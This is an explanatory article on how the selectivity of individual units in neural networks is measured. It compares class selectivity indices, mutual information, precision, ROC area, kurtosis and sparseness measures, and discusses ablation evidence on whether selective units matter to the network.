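# Class Selectivity, Kurtosis and Whether Selective Units Matter in Neural Networks

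## What a unit's selectivity is, and two questions about it

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function made up of many small ones, called units or neurons. Each unit combines the numbers it receives into a single output number. A unit is selective when its output is high for a narrow range of inputs and low for the rest. For example, some units in image classifiers respond mostly to pictures of one kind of thing, such as cats. Researchers have spent a lot of effort finding such units because people can name what they respond to, and it was natural to assume that these units were also the important ones. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested this assumption by removing units from image classifiers. They reported that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network's performance dropped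 without it. Researchers have since disagreed about what that result means.

### Units, layers and a unit for beds

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each class, or label, it can choose. Its units are arranged in layers. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias) and, in most of the networks discussed here, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that picture. Training gradually adjusts the weights and biases until the right class tends to get the highest score. Nobody decides in advance what a unit in the middle of the network will respond to.

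The example throughout this section is unit 115 in the fifth layer of AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet on 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of place, then found the pictures that activated each unit most strongly. For unit 115, those pictures showed beds.

The fifth layer of AlexNet is convolutional, which means that it applies each small set of weights at every position in the picture. Each set produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with high values wherever its pattern appears. Researchers usually count the whole map as one unit. Morcos and colleagues averaged each map into one number per picture before measuring its selectivity, and "the bed unit's activation" can be read the same way here.

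The 365 classes include "bedroom" and "youth hostel" but not "bed". The network was trained only on labels for whole scenes, so a unit for beds presumably arose because beds help distinguish scenes. *Places* (2016), the paper on the photograph collection, compares two copies of AlexNet and finds more units for beds, chairs and buildings in the copy that learned scenes, and more for the heads of dogs and people in the copy that learned objects. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) studied a different scene classifier and scored all 512 units of its last convolutional layer against 1,825 labelled concepts. The units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit responded to airplanes, although the training labels included only scenes such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", and pictures of those scenes do not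 always contain an airplane.

Selectivity for a class can differ from selectivity for a feature, which is, loosely, a property of the input, such as containing a bed. Features are hard to define strictly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and tentatively favour one, a property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own unit. A unit that responds equally to every bed will be active for bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms, so it is very selective for beds but only moderately selective for any one class. Morcos and colleagues measured only class selectivity, and they cautioned that their conclusions might not apply to features.

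"Fires for beds" is also a simplification. One object often has several units. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) counts six units for lamps in one network, each for a particular type of lamp, and nine for people. Even the best unit for an object may be only loosely selective. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) takes the top-scoring bus unit from each of three networks and plots its activations for buses and for everything else. Buses gave higher activations on average, but the units were far less selective than the most selective ones known from recurrent networks, which process their input as a sequence. If the nine pictures that activate a unit most strongly are all of beds, you still know very little about its weaker responses.

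### Units with several meanings

Many units cannot be named by what they respond to. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) contrasts a "cat neuron", which is active for cats and inactive otherwise, with a "confusing neuron", whose responses to burgers, giraffes, houses and planes follow no visible rule. Researchers call a unit monosemantic if it responds to one coherent feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context.

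The word "unrelated" matters in that definition, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) makes explicit. The bed unit responds to both bedrooms and youth hostels, but this doesn't make it polysemantic, because one feature explains both responses. It would be polysemantic if it also responded to, say, snowfields. The same paper traces the idea that one unit can represent several features back to Geoffrey Hinton's work in 1981.

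The leading explanation for polysemantic units relies on the idea of a direction. The activations of a layer with *n* units are a list of *n* numbers, which is a point in *n*-dimensional space with one axis for each unit. A weighted combination of units is a direction in that space, and a single unit is the special case in which the direction runs along one axis. The network might represent "bed" along the axis of unit 115, or it might just as well represent it as 0.6 of one unit plus 0.8 of another, in which case there would be no bed unit to find. The next layer could use either representation equally well, since its units compute weighted sums.

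Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has units, so that features have to share units. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a very small network that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

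Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference, so when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. This does little harm when features are rare, because two of them are seldom active together and because setting negative totals to zero removes many of the small errors. Large layers can fit far more features this way than a two-dimensional example suggests. A space of *n* dimensions holds at most *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with *n*.

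If a layer has more features than axes, some axes must serve several features, which makes some units polysemantic. To explain why clean units, which represent a single feature, can still occur, Elhage and colleagues point to the step that sets negative totals to zero. It acts on each unit separately, which makes the axes special and makes features somewhat more likely to line up with them. Both kinds of unit appeared in their experiments. They say it is very unclear how far results from tiny networks on artificial data extend to real ones, though they also say that clean units seem to be rare in large language models. A unit with a narrow response may therefore represent one feature cleanly, or it may be one of many units over which a feature is spread.

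### Neurons and populations in the brain

The practice of describing a unit by what excites it comes from neuroscience. An experimenter varies one property of a stimulus, such as the angle of a bar on a screen, and records how fast a cell fires at each value. The plot of firing rate against angle is the cell's tuning curve, and a narrow peak means the cell is selective. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed in 1959 that certain cells in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges in a particular place. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes the view that grew out of such work, in which cells further along the visual pathway respond to larger areas and more complex shapes, until some respond to an individual object however it looks.

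The extreme case of selectivity is the "grandmother cell", a cell that responds to one specific and meaningful thing and to nothing else. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed in 1967 that the brain contains "gnostic" neurons, single cells for faces, hands, places and the like. The name "grandmother cell" comes from a comic story that Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT at about the same time. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) reprints it. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother and destroys all of them in the brain of Philip Roth's character Portnoy, who still remembers the blintzes he ate but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

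Horace Barlow's 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology* gave single cells a central place in perception, but Barlow did not believe in grandmother cells. He thought one cell could not capture the many aspects of a percept, and proposed that a small number of cells do it together. He called them "cardinal" cells because cardinals rank below popes and are more numerous. The name was a play on the single "pontifical" cell, to which consciousness attaches, that William James had written of in 1890.

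On the opposing view, the information lies in the pattern of activity across a population of cells. One cell responds to wrinkles, another to white hair, a third to several different old women, and only the combination identifies your grandmother. The evidence has been mixed. In 2005 researchers reported human cells that respond very selectively, including one that, according to Scientific American's *One Person, One Neuron?*, "responds almost exclusively" to Bill Clinton. Gross's laboratory had found cells in the monkey cortex that prefer faces, but he notes that even the most selective of these usually respond, more weakly, to a variety of faces, and he suspects that they work as a specialized group. Barrett and colleagues go further towards the population view. They write that cleanly tuned cells are relatively uncommon, and that cells with ambiguous tuning often hold a lot of information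 about the task, especially when analysed together.

### Responding to something and being used for it

Lettvin's surgeon recorded which cells responded to mothers, then removed them to see what the patient lost. These steps answer different questions, what a unit responds to and what the network uses it for.

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction precise. For a feature *s* and a response *r*, *sensitivity* is *I*(*s*;*r*)/*H*(*s*) and *specificity* is *I*(*s*;*r*)/*H*(*r*). Here *H* is entropy, which measures how uncertain or variable a quantity is, and *I*(*s*;*r*) is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. For the bed unit, sensitivity is how well you could guess from the activation whether the picture contains a bed, and specificity is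 how much of the variation in the activation is explained by whether there is a bed. The response is *invariant* if, once you know whether there is a bed, nothing else about the picture, such as the colour of the walls, helps to predict the activation.

Recordings are enough to estimate all of these if they cover the right alternatives. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experimenter who looks for a response to ripe apples, but uses a variety that is red when ripe and ends up finding a response to red. Similarly, a "bed" unit could be responding to pillows.

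Unlike the other three, their fourth property, functionality, is causal. A response is functional if later stages get their information about the feature from it. A brain area might carry information about an apple's ripeness only because activity spills into it from a neighbouring area, and play no part in the decision to eat the apple. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) likewise hold that calling activity a representation implies that downstream neurons use it, and that the way to find out is to manipulate the activity and watch behaviour. In the classic experiment, Salzman and colleagues stimulated motion-sensitive cells in monkeys, which shifted the animals' reports of motion towards the cells' preferred direction.

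Such interventions are easy in an artificial network. The most common is ablation, which means fixing a unit's activation at a constant, running the inputs through the network again and measuring how much its performance drops. The constant is usually zero or the unit's average activation. Morcos and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that fixing units at their average hurt performance more than fixing them at zero.

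The two questions can have very different answers. For example, in a made-up layer of two units, unit A responds only to beds, and unit B responds to indoor scenes in general and somewhat more to bedrooms.

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 10 | 6 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 4 |
| Beach | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the next layer computes its bedroom score as 0 × A + 1 × B − 5, and the network answers "bedroom" whenever the score is above zero. The scores are 1, −1 and −4, so the network is right every time. Fixing A at zero changes nothing, because its weight is zero. Fixing B at zero makes every score −5, so the network misses every bedroom. The usual class selectivity index runs from 0 to 1 and compares a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most with its average for the other classes. The index is 1 for A and about 0.4 for B, so it ranks A higher even though only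 B affects the network's answers.

If the bedroom score is instead A + B − 5, bedrooms score 11. They score 1 with A fixed at zero and 5 with B fixed at zero, so the network still recognises them unless it loses both units. Removing one unit at a time would make both seem unimportant, although the network uses both. Gross makes the same point about grandmother cells, saying that there might be many for one grandmother and that losing one or two need not destroy the percept. When ablating a unit does no damage, the network may not use that unit, or other units may make up for its loss.

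A unit can also matter in ways not suggested by the images that activate it most. If A, which responds to beds, has a large negative weight in the *kitchen* score, it helps rule out kitchens. When Zhou and colleagues ablated the real bed unit, the network became much worse at recognising bedrooms and youth hostels, while its overall accuracy barely changed.

The experiments in the following sections test different things. Selectivity and sparseness scores describe a unit's responses, but on their own they don't show whether the network uses the unit. Ablating a unit shows whether a trained network depends on it when everything else is left in place. Training networks with a penalty or a reward on selectivity can show whether they need selective units to learn a task. Setting a unit's activation by hand shows that it is enough to change the output, though sometimes only at values that no ordinary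 input would produce. Removing whole sets of units from a large model also removes some of the units that could compensate for one another, but it doesn't show which units in the set mattered. Comparing scores with human judgments tests whether a high score means that a unit has a single meaning.

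## Measures that use class labels

If every image in a test set has a class label, researchers can score a unit's selectivity by comparing its average activations for the different classes, looking up the labels of the few images that activate it most, or treating it as a detector for one class and counting its mistakes. In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) applied four such measures to AlexNet and got very different estimates. Lado (2025) compared several scores for units that respond to faces.

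### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues adapted their index from neuroscience. They cite work on cells tuned to orientation (De Valois and colleagues, 1982), to motion (Britten and colleagues, 1992) and to learned visual categories (Freedman and Assad, 2006). For a cell that prefers bars at one angle, the usual index compares the firing rate at that angle, *P*, with the rate at the angle 90° away, *O*:

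(*P* − *O*) / (*P* + *O*)

A cell that fires equally at both angles scores 0, and one that fires only at its preferred angle scores 1. Dividing by the sum removes the effect of the cell's overall firing rate, so rates of 40 and 10 spikes per second give the same score, 0.6, as rates of 4 and 1.

To use this on classes, Morcos and colleagues average a unit's activation over all the test images of each class, which gives one class-conditional mean per class. If *m* is the highest of these means and *r* is the mean over all the other classes, the class selectivity index (SI) is

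SI = (*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

The index is 0 if every class produces the same average and 1 if only one class activates the unit. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) computes it the same way. Gale and colleagues compute *r* over all the images outside the class, which gives the same result when the classes are equal in size.

If a unit averages 10 for one of ten classes and 1 for each of the others, its SI is 9/11, or 0.82. If the unit instead averages 10 for five classes and 0 for the other five, *r* is 40/9, about 4.4, and the SI drops to 0.38. The second unit splits the classes in half, which is useful to a classifier, but it doesn't favour any one of them. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score.

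A high SI means that a unit's average response to one class is far above its average response to everything else. The unit may still be inactive for most images of that class, or respond to other classes.

### What breaks the index

The neuroscience index compares two conditions, but the SI compares one class with the average of all the rest, and a large average can hide a lot. If a unit responds equally to *k* out of *C* classes and not at all to the others, the formula simplifies to

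SI = (*C* − *k*) / (*C* + *k* − 2)

With 1,000 classes, a polysemantic unit that responds equally to otters and teapots and to nothing else has an SI of 998/1,000, or 0.998, close to the maximum of 1. A unit that responds equally to 100 of the 1,000 classes still scores 0.82, the same as the unit above that strongly preferred one of ten classes. The bed unit from the previous section would score 0.99 if it responded equally to bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms and to none of the other 362 kinds of place. SI values are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different numbers of classes.

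One check is to recompute the index for the class with the second-highest mean. When Gale and colleagues did this, one AlexNet unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws.

Units that rarely fire are another problem, because a single weak activation can move a unit's SI from 0 to 1. If a unit gives an activation of 0.01 for one image in the test set and 0 for every other image, then *r* is 0 and the SI is *m*/*m*, which is 1 however small *m* is. Without that one response, the formula would be 0/0, which Morcos and colleagues count as a selectivity of 0.

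The same thing happens in less extreme cases. Suppose there are 1,000 classes with 50 test images each, and a unit fires with equal strength for 50 images picked at random out of the 50,000. At least one class must contain a firing image, so *m* is at least 1/50 of the firing strength, while *r* is about 1/1,000 of it. The SI is therefore at least 0.9, even though the unit's firing is unrelated to the classes. A unit that fired at random for half of the images would have an SI of about 0.2.

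The index also depends on a unit's baseline. A unit that has an activation of 10 for one class and 0 for every other class scores 1. A unit with activations of 10 and 1 scores 0.82, and one with 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.06. The next layer's weights and biases can undo these differences in scale and baseline, so all three units give it the same information. Gale and colleagues use a case like the third to show that a unit can separate a class perfectly and still have an SI near zero.

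A unit's inactivity can also identify a class. If a unit averages 10 for nine classes and 0 for the tenth, it identifies the tenth class perfectly, but its SI is 0.06. In *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, Martin (2021) counts such "OFF" units separately from the usual "ON" units.

In convolutional networks, averaging over the feature map can also hide differences between classes that reach the next layer. A map in AlexNet's fifth layer has 13 × 13 = 169 positions. Suppose a lamp unit reaches 16.9 at the one position where a bedroom has a lamp and stays at 0 elsewhere, while beaches produce a faint 0.1 at every position. Both average 0.1, so the index shows no difference between bedrooms and beaches. The next layer still receives different inputs, with a peak of 16.9 for the bedroom and 0.1 for the beach, because AlexNet passes on only the highest activation in each small patch of the map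 (max pooling).

### Negative activations

The selectivity index ranges from 0 to 1 only if activations are never negative. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) states this assumption, which holds there because the activations are taken after a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Leavitt and Morcos do the same in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), which also uses the index as a term in the training loss.

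Many newer networks use a function called GELU instead. For a total *t*, it outputs *t* × Φ(*t*), where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*. As *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows, the output is negative for every negative *t* and fades back to zero as *t* becomes very negative. The lowest value is about −0.17. That is small, but many class averages in a GELU layer can end up slightly below zero, and the formula then gives strange results:

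- Means of 0.5 and −0.1 give 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.
- Means of 0.11 and −0.1 give 0.21/0.01, or 21.
- Means of −0.05 and −0.15 give 0.1/(−0.2), or −0.5.

Gale and colleagues note that the index can exceed 1 in AlexNet for this reason. Later work adopted a version with absolute values in the denominator. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, use

(*m* − *a*) / (|*m*| + |*a*| + ε)

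where *a* is the mean over all classes, including the top one, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This keeps the score between 0 and 1, but it has its own flaw. Whenever *m* is positive and *a* is negative, the numerator equals |*m*| + |*a*|, so the score is almost exactly 1. Means of 0.01 and −0.01 get the same top score as means of 5 and −0.01. A GELU unit that hovers around zero can therefore look perfectly selective. The version also has a lower ceiling when there are few classes and no negative means, because the top class counts towards *a*. A unit that responds to only one of ten classes scores 0.82 instead of 1.

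### Mutual information with the class

Mutual information, which the previous section introduced for features in general, works for classes too. The researcher sorts a unit's activations into bins and counts how often each class *c* occurs together with each bin *b*. The mutual information is

*I* = Σ *p*(*c*,*b*) log₂ [ *p*(*c*,*b*) / (*p*(*c*) *p*(*b*)) ]

summed over all classes and bins, and the result is in bits. With ten equally common classes, the most you can learn about the class is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

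A unit that is on for one class and off for the other nine provides 0.47 bits of information about the class. A unit that is on for five classes and off for five provides 1 bit, so mutual information ranks these two units in the opposite order from the SI. The difference is larger for a unit that outputs 1 for the first class, 2 for the second and so on up to 10. Its activation always identifies the class, so it provides the full 3.32 bits, but its SI is only 0.33. For this reason, Morcos and colleagues repeated their ablation analysis with mutual information and found broadly similar results. They also found that batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations during training, lowered the class selectivity of feature maps but raised their mutual information.

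Mutual information handles rare firing much better than the SI. With 1,000 images in ten classes, a unit that fires for a single image has an SI of 1 but provides only about 0.003 bits of information about the class.

High mutual information doesn't tell you which class the unit favours, or whether it favours any. It also doesn't mean that the next layer can easily use the information. A single ReLU unit that reads the ten-level unit can pick out class 10 by responding only above 9.5, but it can't pick out class 5, because its response can only rise or only fall as its input increases. The value also depends on the bin width. If the bins are so narrow that every image gets its own, the bin identifies the image and therefore its class, so even a random unit appears to provide all 3.32 bits.

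### Precision among the top images

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* measures selectivity by asking people. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the 60 images that activated a unit most, cropped to the region that the unit responded to. They named the common theme and marked the images that didn't fit it. They also had to reject three decoy images before they could submit an answer. A unit's precision is the share of its top images that fit the theme:

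precision = (top images that fit) / (top images shown)

One unit scored 96% for legs, another 84% for lamps, and a third only 54% for shrubs. When counting the kinds of concept a layer represents, the paper includes only units that scored above 75%, which were about 60% of the units in each layer.

In this original form, the theme can be anything a worker can name. Gale and colleagues replace the workers with class labels. They take a unit's top 100 images and find the largest share that belongs to a single class. This is cheaper, but it limits the possible themes to the classes in the dataset.

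High precision means that a unit's strongest activations come from one kind of thing. If a class has 1,000 images, the top 60 contain at most 6% of them, and the unit may not respond to the other 94%. Images from other classes may activate it almost as strongly as the top 60 do. The score also has an arbitrary ceiling for small classes, since even a perfect detector for a class with 50 images scores only 50/60, or 83%.

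*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) also defines a "class selectivity index", but computes it from the class labels of a unit's top *N* images, weighting each label by how strongly its image activated the unit. The index is 1 if one class accounts for the responses and 0 if *N* different classes are needed. Scores from the two indices aren't comparable.

### Localist and top-class selectivity

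The strictest measure comes from the debate over grandmother cells. Bowers and colleagues (2014) count a unit as localist for a class if every member of the class activates it more than every non-member does:

lowest activation within the class > highest activation outside it

Some small recurrent networks that modelled short-term memory contained localist units for particular letters and words. A localist unit detects its class perfectly, because some activation threshold separates that class from all others without error. A unit can be very close to localist and still fail this test because of one odd or mislabelled image among thousands.

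Bowers's group also used a graded score, which is above zero only when the two sets of activations don't overlap, and counted units as localist if their score passed a cut-off. As Martin points out, the cut-off was 0.5 in one paper, 0.1 in another and 0.3 in a third, so the counts in these papers aren't comparable.

Top-class selectivity, which Gale and colleagues introduced, relaxes the all-or-nothing rule. They find the image that activates the unit most and count how many images of its class come before the first image from any other class:

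top-class selectivity = (class images above all non-class images) / (all images in the class)

A score of 100% is the same as being localist. Their later paper, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, calls the same score "recall with perfect precision" and also gives a version that tolerates 5% of errors.

A high score is strong evidence that the unit separates the class from everything else, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for all 100 goldfinches, 11 for one canary and 0 for everything else. The top image is the canary, so the score is computed for canaries and is 1% if there are 100 of them, even though the unit is an excellent goldfinch detector.

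### Hit rates, false alarms and the ROC curve

Signal-detection measures treat a unit as a detector with a threshold: any image that activates it above the threshold counts as a guess that the image belongs to the class. Two rates describe how well it does:

- hit rate = class images above the threshold / all class images
- false-alarm rate = non-class images above the threshold / all non-class images

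Lowering a unit's activation threshold raises both its true-positive rate and its false-positive rate for a class. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* chooses the class and threshold that give the largest difference between the two rates, and calls this difference maximum informedness. A score of 1 means the unit detects the class perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing.

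A unit can have high informedness even if most of the images that activate it are from other classes. Suppose there are 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, and a unit has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its informedness is 0.90, but 950 images of its class and 49,950 others activate it above the threshold, so 98% of the images that activate it are from other classes. The same paper reports "false alarm rates" above 99% for a unit with an informedness of 0.91. These must be percentages of the images that activate the unit, because an informedness of 0.91 requires a false-alarm rate, as defined above, of at most 9%.

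To avoid choosing a threshold, you can plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a random image from the class activates the unit more than a random image from outside it, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. Britten and colleagues used this analysis in their 1992 study to compare how well single cells and monkeys could tell directions of motion apart.

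The area doesn't depend on a unit's scale or baseline, and it is close to 0.5 for a unit that fires for a single image. But like the SI, it can be misleading when there are many classes. The otter-and-teapot unit gets an area of 0.9995 for otters, because teapots are only one of the 999 other classes. Its precision for otters is only about 50%, which shows that it isn't selective for otters alone.

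The table gives scores for seven made-up units on ten classes of 100 images each. Precision, top-class selectivity and ROC area are for one class with the unit's highest average activation. Precision is calculated from the 60 images that activate the unit most, and where activations tie, it is averaged over random orderings.

| Unit's activations | SI | Mutual information (bits) | Precision | Top-class selectivity | ROC area |
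|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for one class, 0 for the rest | 1 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 10 for one class, 1 for the rest | 0.82 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.9 for one class, 0.8 for the rest | 0.06 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Above 0 for one image only | 1 | 0.003 | 11% | 1% | 0.505 |
| 10 for five classes, 0 for five | 0.38 | 1 | 20% | 0% | 0.78 |
| 10 for nine classes, 0 for one | 0.06 | 0.47 | 11% | 0% | 0.56 |
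| 1, 2, 3 … 10 for the ten classes | 0.33 | 3.32 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

All of these measures except mutual information compare one class with everything else, which can hide structure in the rest of the responses. Martin gives the example of a unit that Berkeley and colleagues found in 1995 in a network trained on logic problems. Its activations fall into four separate bands. The top three correspond to problems with "or", "not both … and" and "if … then", while the lowest contains problems with no common feature. By any one-against-the-rest score, the unit would be selective for whichever connective is at the top. To see the bands, you have to plot the activation for every input.

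## Kurtosis and sparseness measures that need no labels

Class-based scores depend on a dataset's labels, so they could measure the bed unit's selectivity only through scenes where beds appear. Kurtosis and sparseness measures are computed without labels, from the distribution of a unit's activations. A unit scores high if it is inactive for most images and strongly active for a few, whatever those few images have in common.

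The running example is a unit that outputs 1 for a fraction *p* of images and 0 for the rest. Real units have graded activations, but this on/off unit makes the formulas easy to compare.

### Excess kurtosis

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, or how much of its variation comes from rare, extreme values. For activations *x* with mean *x̄*, the formula is

excess kurtosis = [mean of (*x* − *x̄*)⁴] / [mean of (*x* − *x̄*)²]² − 3

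The fourth power gives extreme values most of the weight. The division cancels the unit's scale, and subtracting 3 gives a normal distribution a score of 0. Some papers leave out the subtraction, so a normal distribution scores 3. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* (2021) uses the term "reduced kurtosis" for the version with the subtraction.

The on/off unit has a mean of *p*. It is 1 − *p* above the mean for a fraction *p* of images and *p* below it for the others. The average squared difference is therefore *p*(1 − *p*), and the average fourth power is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 3*p*(1 − *p*)), which gives

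excess kurtosis = (1 − 6*p*(1 − *p*)) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

The excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest value any distribution can have, when the unit is on for half of the images. It is about 5.1 at *p* = 0.1 and about 95 at *p* = 0.01. For small *p* it is close to 1/*p* − 5, so it keeps growing as the unit fires more rarely.

In *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, Field (1994) proposed high kurtosis as the sign of a sparse neural code. He contrasted two ways a visual system could exploit the regularities of natural scenes. A compact code describes scenes with as few cells as possible. A sparse distributed code uses many cells that respond about equally often across all the scenes, but only a few respond to any one scene. Using 55 natural scenes, Field found that kurtosis peaked when the bandwidths of the model's filters matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex. Researchers now also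 compute kurtosis for artificial units, as in *Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding Accounts for Emergence of Complex Neural Response Properties*. They also compute it over a language model's vocabulary, as a possible sign that a unit has a single meaning.

Kurtosis doesn't distinguish rare activity from rare inactivity. The formula stays the same if you swap *p* and 1 − *p*, so a unit that is on for 99% of images scores 95, the same as one that is on for 1%. Adding a constant to every activation doesn't change the kurtosis either.

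### Treves–Rolls, Vinje–Gallant and Hoyer

Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls used a simpler ratio in their work on the storage capacity of neural networks. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli in the Primate Temporal Visual Cortex*, applied it to recordings from monkeys:

*a* = (mean of *x*)² / (mean of *x*²)

For the on/off unit this is *p*²/*p*, or *p*. With graded activations, *a* is roughly the proportion of stimuli to which the unit responds. Confusingly, *a* is called "sparseness" even though a low value means a sparse response.

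Unlike kurtosis, *a* depends heavily on the baseline. Rolls and Tovee showed monkeys 68 images, 23 of them faces, and recorded from cells that responded mainly to faces. The average *a* was 0.65, but it fell to 0.33 when they subtracted each cell's spontaneous firing rate. They gave more weight to the 0.65 figure because their models of memory networks need the total firing rate arriving at each connection. In an artificial network, the next layer's bias can cancel a constant baseline, which is a reason to prefer a score that doesn't depend on it.

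The Vinje–Gallant index, from 2000, reverses the scale and corrects for the number of images *n*:

*S* = (1 − *a*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

The measure is 0 if a unit responds equally to every image and 1 if it responds to only one. When there are many images, the on/off unit scores about 1 − *p*.

The Hoyer measure comes from signal processing:

Hoyer = (√*n* − Σ*x* / √(Σ*x*²)) / (√*n* − 1)

The Hoyer measure also depends only on *a* and *n*, because Σ*x* / √(Σ*x*²) equals √(*n* × *a*). With many images, it is about 1 − √*a*, or 1 − √*p* for the on/off unit. The Hoyer and Vinje–Gallant measures always rank units scored on the same images in the same order.

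All three measures assume that activations aren't negative. If a unit's activations are normally distributed with mean 0, *a* is 0 and the Vinje–Gallant index is 1, the score of a perfectly sparse unit. *Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity in Mouse V1* avoids this by using absolute values in the mean, which lowers the index for the same unit to about 0.36. GELU units, whose outputs can be slightly negative, need a similar correction.

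### The Gini index and six criteria

Economists use the Gini index to measure how unequally people share wealth. For a unit, the "people" are images and the "wealth" is activation. If you sort the activations from smallest, *x*₍₁₎, to largest, *x*₍ₙ₎, and call their total *T*, then

Gini = 1 − 2 Σ (*x*₍ₖ₎ / *T*) × (*n* − *k* + ½) / *n*

summed over *k* from 1 to *n*. For the on/off unit this is exactly 1 − *p*.

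Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six criteria, four of which come from Dalton's work on inequality of wealth:

- Robin Hood: moving some activation from a high value to a lower one, without swapping their order, lowers the score.
- Scaling: multiplying every value by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Rising Tide: adding the same amount to every value lowers the score.
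- Cloning: duplicating the whole list changes nothing.
- Bill Gates: once one value is large enough, raising it further raises the score.
- Babies: adding zeros raises the score.

Only the Gini index meets all six. The Hoyer measure fails only Cloning, which it nearly meets when the list is long. Hurley and Rickard's table also includes kurtosis, which meets Scaling, Rising Tide and Bill Gates, but their formula doesn't subtract the mean or adjust for the length of the list. Excess kurtosis meets Cloning, because it depends only on the proportions of the different values, and fails Rising Tide, because adding a constant to every value doesn't change it. It also fails Robin Hood. Changing the list 0, 1, 3, 5 to 0, 2, 3, 4 spreads the total more evenly but raises excess kurtosis from −1.43 to −1.15.

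The table compares the measures on five units, assuming a large number of images.

| Unit's activations | Excess kurtosis | Treves–Rolls *a* | Vinje–Gallant | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for 50% of images, 0 for the rest | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 1 for 10%, 0 for the rest | 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| 1 for 1%, 0 for the rest | 95 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1 for 99%, 0 for the rest | 95 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
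| 2 for 1%, 1 for the rest | 95 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The bottom three units differ only in baseline and sign, so they give the next layer the same information. They have the same kurtosis, but the sparseness measures score the first as very sparse and the other two as not sparse at all. A disadvantage of kurtosis is that it spreads units out very unevenly. When Hurley and Rickard gradually made a set of on/off values sparser, their version of kurtosis barely changed until the set was already quite sparse, then rose sharply.

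### Rare firing and meaningful firing

Hurley and Rickard assume that a sparsity measure should give the same score when the values are reordered. For a unit, reordering the values changes which images produce which activations. None of these measures can therefore show whether the images that activate a unit have anything in common.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images in 100 equal classes. One unit is on for all 100 images of lamps, and another is on for 100 images picked at random. Both have an excess kurtosis of 95 and a Gini index of 0.99, and so does a unit that is on for 50 otters and 50 teapots. Measures that use labels easily separate the first two units. The area under the ROC curve is 1 for the lamp unit and about 0.5 for the random one. Even the class selectivity index, which rare firing inflates, is 1 for the lamp unit and typically about 0.6 for the random one.

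### Outliers and sample size

A single image can dominate a unit's kurtosis. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for 1,000 of 10,000 images and 0 for the rest. If one of those 1,000 activations is changed to 30, the excess kurtosis jumps from 5.1 to about 2,480, while the Vinje–Gallant index rises from 0.90 to 0.94 and the Gini index stays at 0.90. If you rank units by kurtosis, the top units may each be there because of one unusual image.

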